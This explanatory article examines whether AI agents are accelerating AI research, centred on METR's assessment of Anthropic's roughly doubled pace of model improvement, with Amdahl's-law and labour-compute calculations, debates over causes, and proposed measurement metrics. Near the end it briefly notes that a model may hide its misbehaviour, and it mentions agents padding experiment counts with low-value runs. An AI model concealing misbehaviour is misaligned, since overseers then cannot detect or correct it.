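Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The increase therefore can't simply be due to more productive people adopting the tools first. But an employee might start using a new tool just as a busy project begins, and the models were improving during the same period. Anthropic also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts as agents spread through the company. Sales and contracts are harder to inflate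 than lines of code, but research has no equally simple unit to count.

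## Is AI research itself speeding up because of agents?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving about twice as fast since late 2025 as they did before, at least on well-specified tasks. Agents probably account for a good part of the speedup, but how large a part is much less certain. The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of that one company, and Anthropic has kept most of the details private.

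When researchers work faster, AI research doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount, because progress also depends on experiments, which take computing power and time, and on decisions that people still make themselves.

### The slow parts set the pace

If agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, a project that took 100 hours takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours. The whole project therefore goes about 2.2 times as fast. In general, if agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor of s, the overall speedup is:

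S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first used for parallel processors. With p at 60%, the speedup cannot pass 2.5, however fast the agents become. Making agents 100 times as fast as people, instead of 10 times, would raise the speedup only from 2.2 to about 2.5, but keeping them at 10 times and giving them 80% of the work would raise it to 3.6.

In the first example, the part that people still do grows from 40% of the time to 87%. OpenAI expects a similar shift in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks. The 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this issue about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project.

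The formula leaves out computing power, which makes it too optimistic. If the 100-hour project also involved 60 hours of waiting for training runs, it would go from 160 hours to 106, a speedup of only 1.5. The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out how people can reorganise their work. A researcher can start a second project while the first one trains, or have agents run many small tests before running a large one, and so get more out of the same processors.

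### From faster researchers to faster progress

Many researchers who study this question use a more flexible model, in which labour and computing power can partly replace each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, including the work of AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. If agents made every researcher twice as productive and C stayed the same, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.55).

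Better software is only part of overall progress, since companies also train each generation of models with more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace without faster growth in training compute. That range implies that software normally contributes between half and two-thirds of progress. With a share of 60% and Greenblatt's exponent, the estimates of uplift from the previous section would have these effects:

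| Increase in research labour | Origin of the estimate | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Greenblatt, spring 2026 | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times | Kwa, from the code Anthropic merged in mid-2026 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | Poll of Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 2.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | Newer polls of Anthropic's staff | 3.9 times | 2.8 times |

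The first row matches the 1.2 that Todd gave in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He concluded then that AI wasn't helping Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the company's unusually strong results.

Cotra adds that these figures apply only at the start of a speedup. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each later improvement takes more work. To keep progress at double speed after several months, she thinks agents might have to multiply labour by about ten, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff report an uplift close to this, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

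### More code and more experiments

A company can measure its researchers' output more easily than their research progress. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and reached its highest level in August since the company began tracking it in January 2025.

Use of Codex rose along with that growth, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly. With twice as many processors, a team could run twice as many experiments without help from agents. The count also gives a ten-minute test the same weight as a week-long training run, and agents can easily add experiments that teach researchers little, as they did on InnovationEval. OpenAI expects progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

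The same report contains incidental evidence that computing power is scarce. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments ready to run. If so, an agent that produces ideas and code even faster may mainly add to the experiments waiting for processors, unless it also helps people choose which ones are most worth running.

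### One scale from many benchmarks

To measure progress itself, researchers need a scale that lasts longer than any one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combined 37 benchmarks when Todd described it. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using a curve much like the one behind METR's time horizons:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

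C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. If a model scores 95% on an old test and 30% on a new one, the difference shows how much harder the new test is. When enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if no single benchmark could distinguish both from their rivals.

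"Twice as fast" on this index means twice as many points a year. The points have no natural unit, so progress could appear to speed up just because part of the scale is stretched. Nguyen and Fithian found this problem with time horizons.

Analysts can also disagree about whether progress is speeding up because they fit different trend shapes to the same scores, particularly when only a few models have come out since the supposed change. Epoch AI compared seven shapes in an analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, including a straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and an exponential curve.

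Anthropic has its own version of the index, called AECI. Todd guessed that it contains more agent and coding tasks than Epoch AI's, but he couldn't get a clear explanation of the difference. On AECI, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's public scale put it on trend. A reader commented under Todd's article that the charts for both results used the same scores from Anthropic, and that the second only converted them to allow comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. Mythos was therefore well ahead of the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but roughly on trend for the industry as a whole.

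According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast on the public index in the middle or later part of that year, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026, METR began investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

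The access was unusually broad. A passage from METR's report in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists measurements from both main stages of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and even forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

METR's main measurement compares how fast Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. The table combines METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them, with two alternative readings of METR's graph.

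| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| A one-off jump with Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.6 times |
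| The same, with the steeper line starting ten weeks later | 1.7 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within METR's preferred analysis. The second row better shows how much the estimate depends on the method, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration.

The last two rows come from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), for which dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the graph in several ways. An unusually large training run could have produced a jump in ability without changing the pace of research. According to dprkay, METR's report rebuts the idea that there was only a jump, but a jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fits the data well. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached double.

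Unreleased models strengthen the case that the trend has steepened. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks that argument no longer holds once the internal models are included. One of the questions Todd left open in the spring was whether the next one or two big releases would also be ahead of trend, and the internal models' scores settle it, since they were mostly ahead of trend on Anthropic's index.

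METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speedup would be a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison less fair.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7.

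Outsiders can follow only part of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR ruled out the most obvious alternative, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers are confident about this. METR also asked staff what they thought was happening. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes brought up hiring. One considered it the main cause, and the other ranked it in the top two. Another researcher preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. According to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause today.

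METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and it doesn't claim that AI started it. This fits the timing, because Claude still led under 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February. But it makes the 80% harder to explain. If something else doubled the pace in October 2025 and AI then added a lot more, the line should have steepened again during 2026. Either the first cause faded as AI took over, or the line did steepen and the data are too noisy to show it. Cotra's point about ideas getting harder to find suggests how the first cause could have faded, since progress would have slowed again without the extra labour from agents.

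The history of OpenAI's models suggests a simpler explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. nostalgebraist points out that each company's pace doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's a year later, and nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's may be the same gain from large-scale training in reasoning, arriving later. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so the fact that Anthropic's has lasted for a year doesn't by itself show that AI is causing it. METR saw data on Anthropic's reinforcement learning that could bear on this and may have good private reasons for rejecting the explanation, but it is hard to rule out from the public evidence.

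Tadepalli objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute researchers use to test their ideas. If agents make researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more processors for their experiments. With a threefold increase in both labour and experiment compute, Greenblatt's formula gives a 1.8-fold gain from the labour and a 1.6-fold gain from the compute. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the gain from experiment compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

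Part of this disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's account, the company bought the extra processors because agents had made them more useful, so AI was still an indirect cause. But the distinction matters to a government deciding what to regulate, and Tadepalli argues that his result favours restricting the computing power companies use for research.

No comparison group could settle these questions, because no company otherwise identical to Anthropic went without agents from October 2025. Other leading companies also use agents heavily.

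### What the benchmarks and the redactions hide

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind on which agents do best. Models might be improving twice as fast at these tasks but more slowly at choosing experiments or judging results, as the tests of open-ended research would suggest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves out this limit and summarises the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

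The redactions are a more serious problem for readers outside Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. As a result, the public can check the analysis of the index fairly well but can hardly check the 80% figure. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

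The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Brinsa attributes the estimate of a doubled pace to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, not all of them.

### How other researchers reacted

Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She also thought it showed that Anthropic had already passed the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. The company announced a few days later that it had.

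The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both.

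The forecasters checked this forecast with several other methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Two of these methods extend trends from Anthropic's staff polls and from its index of the work Claude leads. The methods agree fairly well, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. The forecasters also say METR's report influenced them more than any other source.

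Mowshowitz was less surprised and made only minor changes to his views, because he thought the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. About six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. He was more surprised that so many experts hadn't expected it, including Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full report.

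### Data that could separate the explanations

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, several of which are directly relevant to the disputes about METR's assessment. They recommend using the metrics together because each is misleading in a different way.

| Metric | What it could help establish |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which work agents have taken over, and what now holds researchers up |
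| Number of researchers | How much of the speedup comes from hiring |
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether experiments received more of it, as Tadepalli suspects |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital, such as processors, instead of staff | Whether AI and computing power are replacing human labour |
| Trials that compare people with and without AI | How much agents help with a given research task |

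Companies could collect figures on headcount, computing power and spending fairly easily. Tracking researchers' time takes more work, and running trials takes the most. Even the simple figures are ambiguous, because the share of spending that goes to capital would rise if agents replaced people, but also if processors became more expensive. Todd reports that the price of renting processors rose by about 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

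Some of this information is sensitive for the reason Anthropic gave METR. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures confidentially to governments, which could combine them into industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can also estimate headcount and computing power from public sources. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power, how much of the work AI performs, and how well people oversee it. It has released a first set of its own figures.

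Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure safety research separately from research that makes models more capable. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour, so agents may speed up safety research less. An index built from benchmark scores doesn't measure whether safety research has sped up, even if the index starts rising twice as fast.
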